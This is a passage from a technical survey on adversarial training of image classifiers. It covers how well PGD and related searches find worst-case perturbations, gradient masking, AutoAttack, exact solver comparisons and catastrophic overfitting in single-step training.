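The analysis of the weights is less restrictive. Mianjy and Arora assume that some unit vector $v^*$ separates the two classes with margin $\gamma > \varepsilon$, so that $y\langle v^*, x\rangle \ge \gamma$ for every input $x$ with label $y$. Under attack, $y\langle v^*, x\rangle$ stays at least $\gamma-\varepsilon > 0$, so $v^*$ still classifies every attacked example correctly.

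Let $p_t$ be the wrong-label probability on the attacked example at update $t$, and let $V$ be the weight matrix, scaled to norm 1, in which every hidden unit points along $v^*$ or $-v^*$ according to the sign of its output weight. Each update with learning rate $\eta$ increases $\langle W, V\rangle$ by at least $\eta\,\alpha(\gamma-\varepsilon)\,p_t$. If $\eta$ is small enough, it increases $\|W\|_F^2$ by at most $3\eta$. Since $\langle W, V\rangle$ cannot exceed $\|W\|_F$, training from weights near zero gives

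$$\eta\,\alpha(\gamma-\varepsilon)\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t \le \sqrt{3\eta T}.$$

The average of $p_t$ therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. This is the classic argument for the perceptron, an early linear classifier, and it holds for any width and any attack that respects the budget. The argument would be enough to prove true robustness if the attack were exact. With PGD, it bounds only the error against PGD, so proving true robustness also requires the theorem on the attack.

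The combined theorem bounds the share of inputs for which a perturbation with margin $\beta$ exists. If inputs have length at most 1 and the initial weights are small, about

$$\frac{64(1+\varepsilon)^2}{\alpha^2(\gamma-\varepsilon)^2\xi^2}$$

updates, each on a fresh example, are enough to bring this share down to $2\xi$ in expectation. Each update needs at least $8\varepsilon^2/(\eta\xi)$ attack steps, with $\eta$ now the attack's step size. For $\gamma = 0.2$, $\varepsilon = \alpha = 0.1$ and a share of 10%, the formula gives 310 million updates. For an ordinary ReLU, where $\alpha = 0$, it gives no finite number.

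Moreover, at $\alpha = 0.1$, that share includes only inputs that the network already misclassifies without an attack, so it would be zero for a network with no clean errors, however fragile the network was. The data assumption is also strong. Mianjy and Arora point out that a linear classifier can learn such data robustly, so the data do not require a non-linear network.

### Experiments with the reflected loss

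Mianjy and Arora trained networks with 100 hidden ReLU units to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 and 1, a nearly separable problem. Their attacks, with budgets of 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$ and 2 in $\ell_2$, caused a normally trained network to have the following error rates.

| Attack | Usual loss | Reflected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Basic iterative method (signed steps) | 28.6% | 28.6% |
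| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ budget | 3.3% | 28.6% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ budget | 0.3% | 25.6% |

With two classes, reflection changes the size of the gradient but not its signs, so it doesn't affect methods that use only the signs. The large effect in the third row suggests that this version of PGD steps along the gradient itself. With plain PGD, the usual loss can make a fragile network look almost perfectly robust.

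A network trained against the usual $\ell_2$ attack had an error of 3.4% under the reflected attack, compared with 0.8% for a network trained against the reflected attack itself. Mianjy and Arora infer that adversarial training can succeed without a strong attack. Their CIFAR-10 results support this less. With a budget of 8 levels, a residual network trained with 2 attack steps had a robust accuracy of 20.1%, and one trained with 16 steps had 48.9%. Reflecting the loss changed these figures by little more than 0.1 points.

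With more than two classes, the reflected attack also needs a wrong class as its target, and Mianjy and Arora use the most likely one. They give an example where this fails. Three classes have scores $2x_1$, $x_1$ and $10x_2$, the input is (1, 0) and the budget is 0.3. The attack targets the second class because it has the second-highest score, but no perturbation within the budget can raise that score above the first. Moving the input to (1, 0.3) does cause a misclassification, because the third score rises to 3 while the first stays at 2.

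### Noisy labels and attention layers

Later theorems relax the assumption of clean separable data or change the architecture. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) had already shown that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit noisy training labels and still have nearly the lowest possible error under moderate attacks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) proves a similar result for two-layer networks. Both results rely on assumptions about how the data are generated.

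*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a network with one attention layer, which weighs the patches of an image against one another, followed by a fixed linear output. One patch of each artificial image contains a signal vector $\mu$ that determines the class, and the others contain Gaussian noise orthogonal to the signals. The $\ell_2$ budget applies to each patch separately.

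They prove that training reaches a low worst-case loss and that the robust test error is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-c\,d\,S^2\big(1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|_2\big)^2\Big),$$

where $d$ is the patch dimension, $S$ the signal-to-noise ratio and $c$ a constant. A budget of half the signal's length cuts the exponent to a quarter. For small budgets the attention layer learns to favour the signal. As the budget approaches the length of the signal, the attack cancels that learning, attention stays nearly uniform and the network behaves like a linear model.

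This analysis assumes that the attack finds the exact maximum at every update. It also requires very high dimensions. For 100 training images and a target loss of 0.1, the attention dimension must be about $10^6$ and the patch dimension about $10^{12}$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The networks used in practice are far from all of these settings. They are deep, of moderate width, and trained by signed PGD with a few steps on images that no linear classifier separates well. The CIFAR-10 network above has a robust accuracy of only 48.9%, compared with the near-zero error in several of the theorems, so at least some of their assumptions must fail there. The wide-network argument comes closest to covering the search for perturbations, since it applies to signed PGD with any number of steps, but it does not establish how much worse the perturbations missed by the search are.

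## How close the search comes to the worst perturbation

Stronger searches find perturbations that PGD misses. They typically lower robust accuracy by a few percentage points on networks trained with signed PGD, and can lower it by tens of points on networks with uninformative gradients. For a few small networks, exact solvers have determined which images the network would misclassify under some allowed perturbation. PGD failed to find such a perturbation for between 11% and 43% of those images.

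Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a given search and budget. A search that misses perturbations makes this figure too high.

### A hundred thousand restarts

Mądry and colleagues tested their search by running signed PGD from $10^5$ random points in the box for each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. Each run continued until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image formed a tight cluster with no outliers, on both normally and adversarially trained networks.

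The end points of these runs were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped between end points but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The box therefore seems to contain many separate maxima with similar loss values.

From this they conjectured that no method using only gradients of the loss would find significantly better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand every first-order attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a scheme only has to resist adversaries with limited computing power. They acknowledged that much higher, isolated maxima might exist, but expected first-order methods to have trouble finding them.

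The experiment suggests only that random starts rarely reach any higher maxima that exist. If a share $q$ of random starts led to a higher maximum, all $10^5$ runs would miss it with probability $(1-q)^{100000}$, which falls below 5% once $q$ exceeds 0.00003. The runs could easily miss a maximum with a smaller share. In the earlier example that summed one loss per pixel, the best maximum was already that rare with ten pixels.

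Searches that reach similar losses can also differ in how many images they cause the network to misclassify. On MNIST, a single 40-step search, the kind used in training, lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from 98.8% to 93.2%. Twenty restarts of 100 steps lowered it to 89.3%. The longer search therefore caused errors on 9.5% of images and the shorter one on 5.6%, so the shorter one missed at least two-fifths of the vulnerable images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.3% without an attack, 50.0% after 7 steps and 45.8% after 20, so the 7-step search missed at least a tenth. If an image's losses cluster near the point where the network's answer changes, a small improvement in the search determines whether the image is misclassified.

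### Measuring the Frank-Wolfe gap

Unlike restarts, which compare one run of a search with another, the Frank-Wolfe gap measures how far a single run is from a stationary point. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10-step signed PGD, attacked the test images with the same search, and sorted the results by gap into 20 groups covering the range from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as the gap decreased.

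They also followed the search on 20 individual images. The gap fell towards zero on all of them, while the loss levelled off at widely different values. They concluded that the gap is a more consistent measure of an attack's strength than the loss.

The gap is consistent because its target is zero for every image, but it is zero at a poor local maximum as well as at the global one. It is also close to zero wherever the gradient is close to zero, because on a box of radius $\varepsilon$ the gap is at most $2\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel $i$.

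A linear network with two classes shows how misleading this can be. As in Mianjy and Arora's analysis, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/(1+e^m)$, where the margin $m$ is the score of the true class minus the score of the other. Suppose that $m = 10$ at the clean image and that the budget allows a perturbation to lower it by 12. The worst perturbation brings the margin to −2, so the network misclassifies the image. But the gap at the clean image is

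$$\frac{12}{1+e^{10}} \approx 0.0005,$$

near the bottom of Wang and colleagues' range. The search looks almost finished before it has taken a step.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, low gaps went with low accuracy. If vanishing gradients had dominated, low gaps would have gone with high accuracy, so the gap probably did track the search's progress on their network. It may not do so on other networks.

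Floating-point arithmetic can make the computed gradient exactly zero, which stops signed PGD from moving. Yu and Xu show in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* that this happens in single precision when the highest score exceeds the second highest by more than about 103. The exponential in the cross-entropy loss, $e^{-103}$, is then too small for the number format.

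The differences were in the thousands for one defence, neural level sets, but stayed below 10 for a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Double precision only raises the threshold to about 744, and it requires considerably more computation.

### Gradient masking

Researchers call it gradient masking when a network has no useful gradients for a search to follow, even though perturbations that fool it may exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can cause it:

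- An operation with no derivative, or one that is numerically unstable, makes the gradient missing or wrong.
- Random changes to the input or the network make any single gradient a poor estimate of the average one.
- A very long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at a 2018 machine-learning conference as secure against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues recovered useful gradients, for example by averaging over a defence's randomness or by using a smooth substitute for an operation with no derivative. The search then defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

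Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy with a perturbation budget of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues concluded that its gradients were informative.

They also listed five warning signs of masking, each of which suggests that the gradient search is failing. A one-step search may beat an iterative one, or an attack without gradient access may beat one with it. Random sampling may find perturbations that the gradient search misses. The attack's success rate may stay below 100% with an unlimited perturbation budget, or fail to rise as the budget grows.

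The absence of these signs proves little. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample using defences that add random noise to the network.

A recent case shows how large the error can be. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by rewarding them for sampling the correct label. They then ran 250 steps of PGD against one of these classifiers, a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 7.0, fourteen times the common budget of 0.5. The network kept 55.8% accuracy, compared with 5.0% for a network with ordinary training.

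PGD on the reward-trained network itself found successful perturbations for only about 33% of the images. Perturbations computed on the ordinary network and applied to the reward-trained one lowered its accuracy from 88.5% to 8.3%, so successful perturbations existed for at least 80% of the images.

Zou and colleagues traced the failure to the gradients. On the ordinary network, successive gradients during the attack pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reward-trained network the similarity was around −0.2, so the search kept reversing direction. The gradients were also much smaller. They regard this as a useful layer of defence, but acknowledge that the harmful perturbations still exist. Against stronger searches in their tests, reward training alone gave almost no advantage.

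### AutoAttack

PGD can also miss the worst perturbation on networks that weren't designed to mask gradients. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their package, AutoAttack, runs four searches and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

Two of them use Auto-PGD, which for an $\ell_\infty$ budget is signed PGD with momentum and an adaptive step size. The first step size is $2\varepsilon$, enough to cross the box. At set checkpoints, the method halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss. It also halves it if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then. After each reduction, it restarts from the best point found so far.

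A search with a fixed step size can start to loop, so running it for longer may achieve nothing. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses these loops to save computation. On a deterministic network, a search that returns to an earlier point with the same step size will repeat the same path forever, so it can stop without losing any successful attacks. On several ImageNet networks, this often cut the number of iterations by a factor of ten.

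One Auto-PGD search uses cross-entropy, and the other replaces it with the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the true class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves this loss unchanged. If the scores are 10, 8 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/8, or −0.25. It is still −0.25 for 1,000, 800 and 200, where the cross-entropy gradient in single precision is zero. AutoAttack uses a version that aims at one wrong class at a time and tries nine of them.

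The third search, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, rather than the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, alters random squares of pixels and keeps each change that raises the loss. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not directly affect it.

Switching the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average accuracy by four to six points, while adapting the step size lowered it by one or two. Across 43 networks built to resist $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the most successful fixed-step search left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR. Auto-PGD, which adapts the step size, left 54.0% and 48.5%.

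Croce and Hein ran the full package on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks, and more than 30 for eight of these. The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly for four of the 49, including one by Xiao and colleagues from 2020.

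| Network | Original figure | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 79.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.6 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 88.5 |

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy barely lowered the neural level sets network's accuracy from 81.3%, its accuracy without any attack. The targeted DLR search lowered it to 41.2%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant, which changes none of its classifications, also made PGD with cross-entropy far more effective.

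On MNIST, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was the strongest single component against eight of the nine networks. For Mądry and colleagues' network, this may be due to the first layer. They found that it used only three of its 32 filters, each of which had become a threshold of the form $\max\{0, ax - b\}$ with constants $a$ and $b$. Below the threshold, both the output and the gradient are zero. A pixel just below it may be able to cross within the budget, but the gradient doesn't indicate this. Square Attack can cross in one step because it changes pixels by large amounts.

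AutoAttack's default step limit can end the search too early. Liang and colleagues let Auto-PGD run for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 steps on 85 images from a subset of ImageNet. In many cases it found its best loss only after the default limit, and they warn that even the longer runs may have been too short. A higher loss does not always change the classification, so these runs don't show how many more images a longer search would fool. Liang and colleagues propose a general-purpose solver that estimates how close its result is to a stationary point, so that a user can decide whether to continue.

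### Searches on current networks

Robust accuracy has risen a great deal since 2020, but the choice of loss still matters. In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, compared versions of Auto-PGD on recent robust networks. The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of five of these networks, all WRN-28-10s. The budget is 8 levels for $\ell_\infty$ and about 0.5 for $\ell_2$.

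| Dataset and norm | Cross-entropy | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 70.3 | 68.2 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 44.1 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers), $\ell_\infty$ | 68.3 | 66.2 | 64.0 |
| TinyImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 37.4 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.6 |

Searching with the cross-entropy loss overestimates robust accuracy by three points on CIFAR-10 and six on TinyImageNet, compared with the targeted search. With the $\ell_2$ budget, the difference is less than one point.

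The targeted search took about seven times as long on the first network, but its advantage does not depend on the extra computation. Al-Najjar and Jelasity combined a cross-entropy start with a few steps away from an unlikely class, then used the untargeted DLR loss. This lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67.4% in about the same time as the plain untargeted search.

Combining the targeted search with any of the untargeted ones changed the result by less than 0.1 points. This suggests that further searching with Auto-PGD and these losses would find little more on this network. The small change is weaker evidence about the true worst case, because all the combinations include the same targeted search and take steps in the same way.

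### Comparison with exact solutions

A solver that either finds a successful perturbation or proves that none exists gives a much stronger test. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) formulates the question of whether such a perturbation exists as linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1.

Their method first bounds the input $u$ of each ReLU unit over the allowed perturbations. If $u$ cannot change sign, the unit is linear and needs no special treatment. Otherwise $u$ lies between some $l < 0$ and $h > 0$, and the unit gets a variable $a$ that is 0 or 1. Its output $v$ must satisfy

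$$v \ge 0,\quad v \ge u,\quad v \le h\,a,\quad v \le u - l(1-a).$$

The constraints force $v = 0$ when $a = 0$ and $v = u$ when $a = 1$, so they describe the ReLU exactly. The solver then looks for an allowed image that gives a wrong class the highest score. In the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

Tjeng and colleagues determined, for every test image and each of five MNIST networks, whether any allowed perturbation would cause a misclassification. One network had two hidden layers of 200 units and was adversarially trained with PGD. The others were small convolutional networks with certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

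The error rates in the table include images that the network misclassifies without an attack. The last column gives the share that PGD missed among images that the network classifies correctly without an attack but misclassifies under some allowed perturbation.

| Training | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
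| Adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.1, PGD missed about one in nine vulnerable images on the network with certified training and one in eight on the network with adversarial training. The share it missed rose with the budget. At 0.4, PGD gave a robust accuracy of 60.8%, but the true figure was 51.0%.

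A single run of PGD nearly always succeeded when a perturbation much smaller than the budget was enough, but its success rate fell sharply when the smallest successful perturbation was almost as large as the budget. Tjeng and colleagues expected this, because few random starts probably lead to a small region of successful perturbations. They point out that training a network to have many such cases could make it look robust. Ordinary adversarial training might do some of this unintentionally, since it trains only on the perturbations that the search finds.

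The solver is less precise on the networks of most interest. On a convolutional MNIST network with adversarial training, it ran out of time on 3% of the images, so the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed could be anywhere from 3% to 50%. The solver took about a fortieth of the time per image on a network of the same design with certified training, because far fewer of that network's units could change sign.

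The solver could also handle a CIFAR-10 network that had more than 100,000 units and had undergone certified training. PGD missed between 18% and 23% of the vulnerable images on this network, but the network misclassified 73% of images even without an attack.

Other comparisons from the same period also show that PGD misses perturbations on small networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) shows a handwritten eight that a network still classifies correctly after the worst perturbation PGD could find, though an exact solver found an allowed perturbation that makes the network classify it as a two. Plots of the loss around the digit show that the gradient does not always point towards the worst perturbation.

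*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) used a slower search based on semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation over matrices. On ReLU networks with one hidden layer, it found successful perturbations for 30% of the images on which PGD had failed. The search is not exact, so it may have missed some. The percentage is not comparable with the table's last column, because some of the images on which PGD failed may have had no successful perturbation.

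All these exact comparisons predate AutoAttack, which would probably have missed fewer images. They also used much smaller networks than the 2026 tests, so their percentages may not apply to the larger ones.

### What remains of the first-order conjecture

Mądry and colleagues' conjecture does not hold for all networks. The neural level sets network resists PGD with cross-entropy almost perfectly, but fails against another first-order search that uses a different loss.

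For adversarially trained networks with informative gradients, a long first-order search is a fairly good guide to what other first-order searches will find, provided that it uses more than one loss. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by only three points. On more recent networks, better losses lowered robust accuracy by about one to six points compared with Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

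PGD is a less reliable guide to the true worst case. A search without gradients found more perturbations on a PGD-trained MNIST network, and exact solvers found perturbations that PGD had missed on every small network for which they reached a definite answer. The 7-step search used in training is weaker still, since running it for 20 steps lowered a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by four more points than 7 steps did.

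## Training experiments that change the inner search

A stronger inner search usually produces a more robust network, but on CIFAR-10 the gains become small after about eight steps. When training uses only one step per image, the network sometimes loses nearly all its robustness within a single pass through the data. If training avoids this collapse, averaging the network's weights can help more than adding search steps.

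### The original training runs

Mądry and colleagues trained networks with 40 search steps on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10, which reached robust accuracies of 89.3% and 45.8% under their strongest tests. This training reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

Training with the fast gradient sign method was much less successful. At large budgets, the resulting networks had no robustness to signed PGD. Mądry and colleagues explain that a one-step search produces a very restricted set of perturbations, which the network can learn to recognise. Each perturbation depends on the true label, so recognising it can reveal the label, an effect researchers call label leaking. At small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear that one step found nearly the same perturbations as many steps.

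When trained against a strong search, some very small networks learned to predict the same class for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. A network's size therefore limits how strong a search it can usefully train against.

### More steps and better step sizes

The most direct experiment changes only the number of search steps. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tried values from 1 to 16. Without additional data, increasing the number of steps from 4 to 8 raised robust accuracy by 2.59 points, from 8 to 10 by another 0.75, and from 10 to 16 by another 0.51.

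Part of the first gain may come from letting the search move each pixel farther. The step size was the larger of $1.25\varepsilon/K$ and 0.007, where $K$ is the number of steps. With a budget of 8 levels, a pixel can move up to 10 levels in 4 steps, 14 in 8 steps and 29 in 16. The box is 16 levels wide, so the 4-step search cannot cross it.

*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) compared training with 7 attack steps of 2 pixel levels each and training with 2 steps of 8, which have similar total lengths (14 and 16 levels). Under a 100-step attack, the 7-step network had a robust accuracy of 47.2% and the 2-step network had 46.2%, a gain of one percentage point for five extra gradient computations per image.

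Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between 10 and 40 steps when each step was a sixth of the budget. Twelve steps of that size are enough to cross the box. The step size mattered more: with 20 steps, sizes of a half or a quarter of the budget produced the most robust networks. The Frank-Wolfe gaps at the end of training were also more concentrated near zero for these sizes. The losses at the adversarial examples hardly differed between settings, so the gap was a better indicator of final robustness.

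*Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) chose the step size by backtracking, the approach behind Bertsekas's rule. Compared with ten steps of fixed size, this raised robust accuracy under PGD from 87.33% to 88.71%. Both figures are far above the usual CIFAR-10 scores at a budget of 8 levels, so only the difference is informative. Backtracking also made the attack stronger, lowering the ordinary network's robust accuracy to 86.09%.

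### Single-step training and its collapse

To avoid the computation a long search requires, Wong and colleagues revived single-step training in 2020 by starting the search from a random point in the box. This made it competitive with multi-step training, but training could still fail suddenly, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

In the CIFAR-10 runs of *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), single-step training collapsed after about 30 epochs without a random start and after about 180 with one. A short training schedule can therefore end before the collapse occurs.

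Testing only with the training attack does not reveal the collapse. Cevher, Robey, Latorre and two co-authors trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 with single-step perturbations. The final network classified 75.4% of clean images correctly, 94.2% under the single-step attack and none under Auto-PGD. The single-step attack made images easier to classify, which is consistent with label leaking. The best checkpoint from the same training had 41.6% accuracy under Auto-PGD.

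### Why one step stops working

A single large step relies on a linear approximation of the loss across the whole perturbation budget. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measured the largest error of that approximation in the box around each image. The error was of order 10 for a CIFAR-10 network trained with one or two steps, and of order 0.1 with four or more. For comparison, a uniform guess among the ten classes has a loss of about 2.3.

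A one-dimensional loss shows how curvature can hide a high loss from the search:

$$J(\delta) = \sin^2(\pi\delta), \qquad -1 \le \delta \le 1.$$

From a random start at 0.1, the gradient points right. A step of length 1, clipped to the interval, lands at $\delta = 1$, where the loss is 0. The linear approximation gives a loss of about 1.8 there. Four steps of 0.25 from the same start end at 0.6, where the loss is 0.90, close to the true maximum of 1. Because the loss at the single-step perturbation is 0, training on it does not lower the peak at ½.

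Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a collapse in robustness almost batch by batch. Over 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. In finer measurements, this similarity started to fall 200 to 300 batches before the network lost its robustness. By the end, a three-step attack was also misleading, because the network had 86% accuracy against it but failed against a ten-step attack.

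Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost between 69% and 77% of its robust accuracy. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely change the training loss, so training does not correct the drift. This is compatible with the curvature explanation, under which the training loss barely changes because the single-step search no longer finds the perturbations whose loss has risen.

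*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular output. In this account, the training perturbation acts as the trigger, which would also explain why accuracy under the training attack exceeds clean accuracy.

### Preventing the collapse

*SORA* (2026) groups the remedies into those that add noise to the starting point, those that adapt the step size, those that penalise abnormal adversarial examples, and those that start from perturbations found earlier in training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods on the same networks, with the same 100-epoch schedule and no extra data. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs.

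| Training search | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the clean image | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| One step from a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| One step from a wider random start (N-FGSM) | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| One step, with a penalty on misaligned gradients (GradAlign) | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| One step, starting from earlier perturbations (FGSM-PGI) | 79.7% | 49.9% | 44 min |
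| One step, with label information removed (LIET) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| PGD, without weight averaging | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD, with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

GradAlign acts most directly on the curvature of the loss, because it penalises differences between the gradients at neighbouring points. Training with it takes nearly three times as long as training with a random start. N-FGSM is faster than GradAlign and works almost as well.

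Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The single-step methods use weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with PGD in the last row, which also uses it. LIET, a single-step method that Pan and Yao helped to develop, scores half a point lower than that and takes about 37% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, LIET and PGD are about level, at 19.9% and 19.8%.

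In this comparison, LIET has the higher CIFAR-10 accuracy under 50-step PGD, 56.0% against 54.2%, but the lower accuracy under AutoAttack. Averages can also hide failed runs. The standard deviation across the three runs was 5.3 points with a random start and 25.3 points for ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss. ELLE's average was 32.5%, and the large spread suggests that one run had collapsed.

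Pan proposes resetting the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. He tested this on a single-step method that collapsed in half its runs without the reset. All four runs with the reset remained robust, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, about the same as for PGD training with weight averaging.

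The reset acted in only one of the four successful runs, so only that run is direct evidence that it works. When Pan repeated that run with a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, after the average had also begun to drift, and accuracy ended at 7.9%. The reset also does not work for the simplest single-step training, where the average drifts along with the weights. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

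### Weak perturbations first

A weak search can help early in training. Wang and colleagues replaced signed PGD with a single-step search for the first 20 of 120 epochs and found that the final network was more robust. They then built a gradual version, called dynamic training, which stops the search on each image once its Frank-Wolfe gap falls below a threshold. The threshold shrinks from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 epochs.

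On an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, dynamic training raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 40.0% to 42.4% and clean accuracy from 66.3% to 72.2%. Of the images that the network classified correctly without an attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell slightly, from 60% to 59%. The gain in robust accuracy therefore came from classifying more clean images correctly.

Wang and colleagues' wide residual network (WideResNet) was 48.7% accurate under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Here the share of correctly classified images that stayed correctly classified under attack did rise, from 52% to 57%. But every baseline figure matches the one Mądry and colleagues had published, so Wang and colleagues probably did not retrain that network. Under an attack that uses the difference between class scores instead of cross-entropy, accuracy was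 only half a point higher, at 47.3% compared with 46.8%.

Large perturbations can make the weights harder to optimise, which may explain why weak ones help early. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate this with the loss $\ln(1+e^{\theta x})$ at $x = 1$. With a budget of $\varepsilon$, the worst-case loss is

$$\ln\big(1+e^{\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|}\big).$$

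Its slope at $\theta = 0$ is $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ on the right and $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ on the left. For $\varepsilon = 0.6$ both slopes are positive, so training can lower the loss by decreasing $\theta$. For $\varepsilon = 1.2$ the left slope is −0.1, and the minimum is at $\theta = 0$, where the classifier's output does not depend on its input.

For non-linear networks, Liu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the worst-case loss can differ between arbitrarily close weights by up to $2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$, where $L_{\theta x}$ bounds how fast the weight gradient changes with the image. The jump occurs when a tiny change in the weights makes a distant perturbation the worst one. To address this, they start with a small budget, then raise and lower it in cycles. They report higher robust accuracy than with a constant budget, and less sensitivity to the learning rate. Early in training,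 the small budget reduces the loss that the perturbations cause, as does Wang and colleagues' change to the quality of the search.

### Training against the margin

Even a perfect search can be unhelpful if it maximises the wrong quantity. Cevher and co-authors point out that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy need not cause an error, even if another allowed perturbation does. Suppose there are ten classes and the first is correct. One perturbation gives the first class probability 0.11, the second 0.09 and each of the others 0.10, so the answer is still correct and the loss is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the first class 0.49 and the second 0.51, so the answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. Maximising cross-entropy therefore favours the first perturbation. With two classes this conflict disappears, because the loss rises whenever the wrong class becomes more probable.

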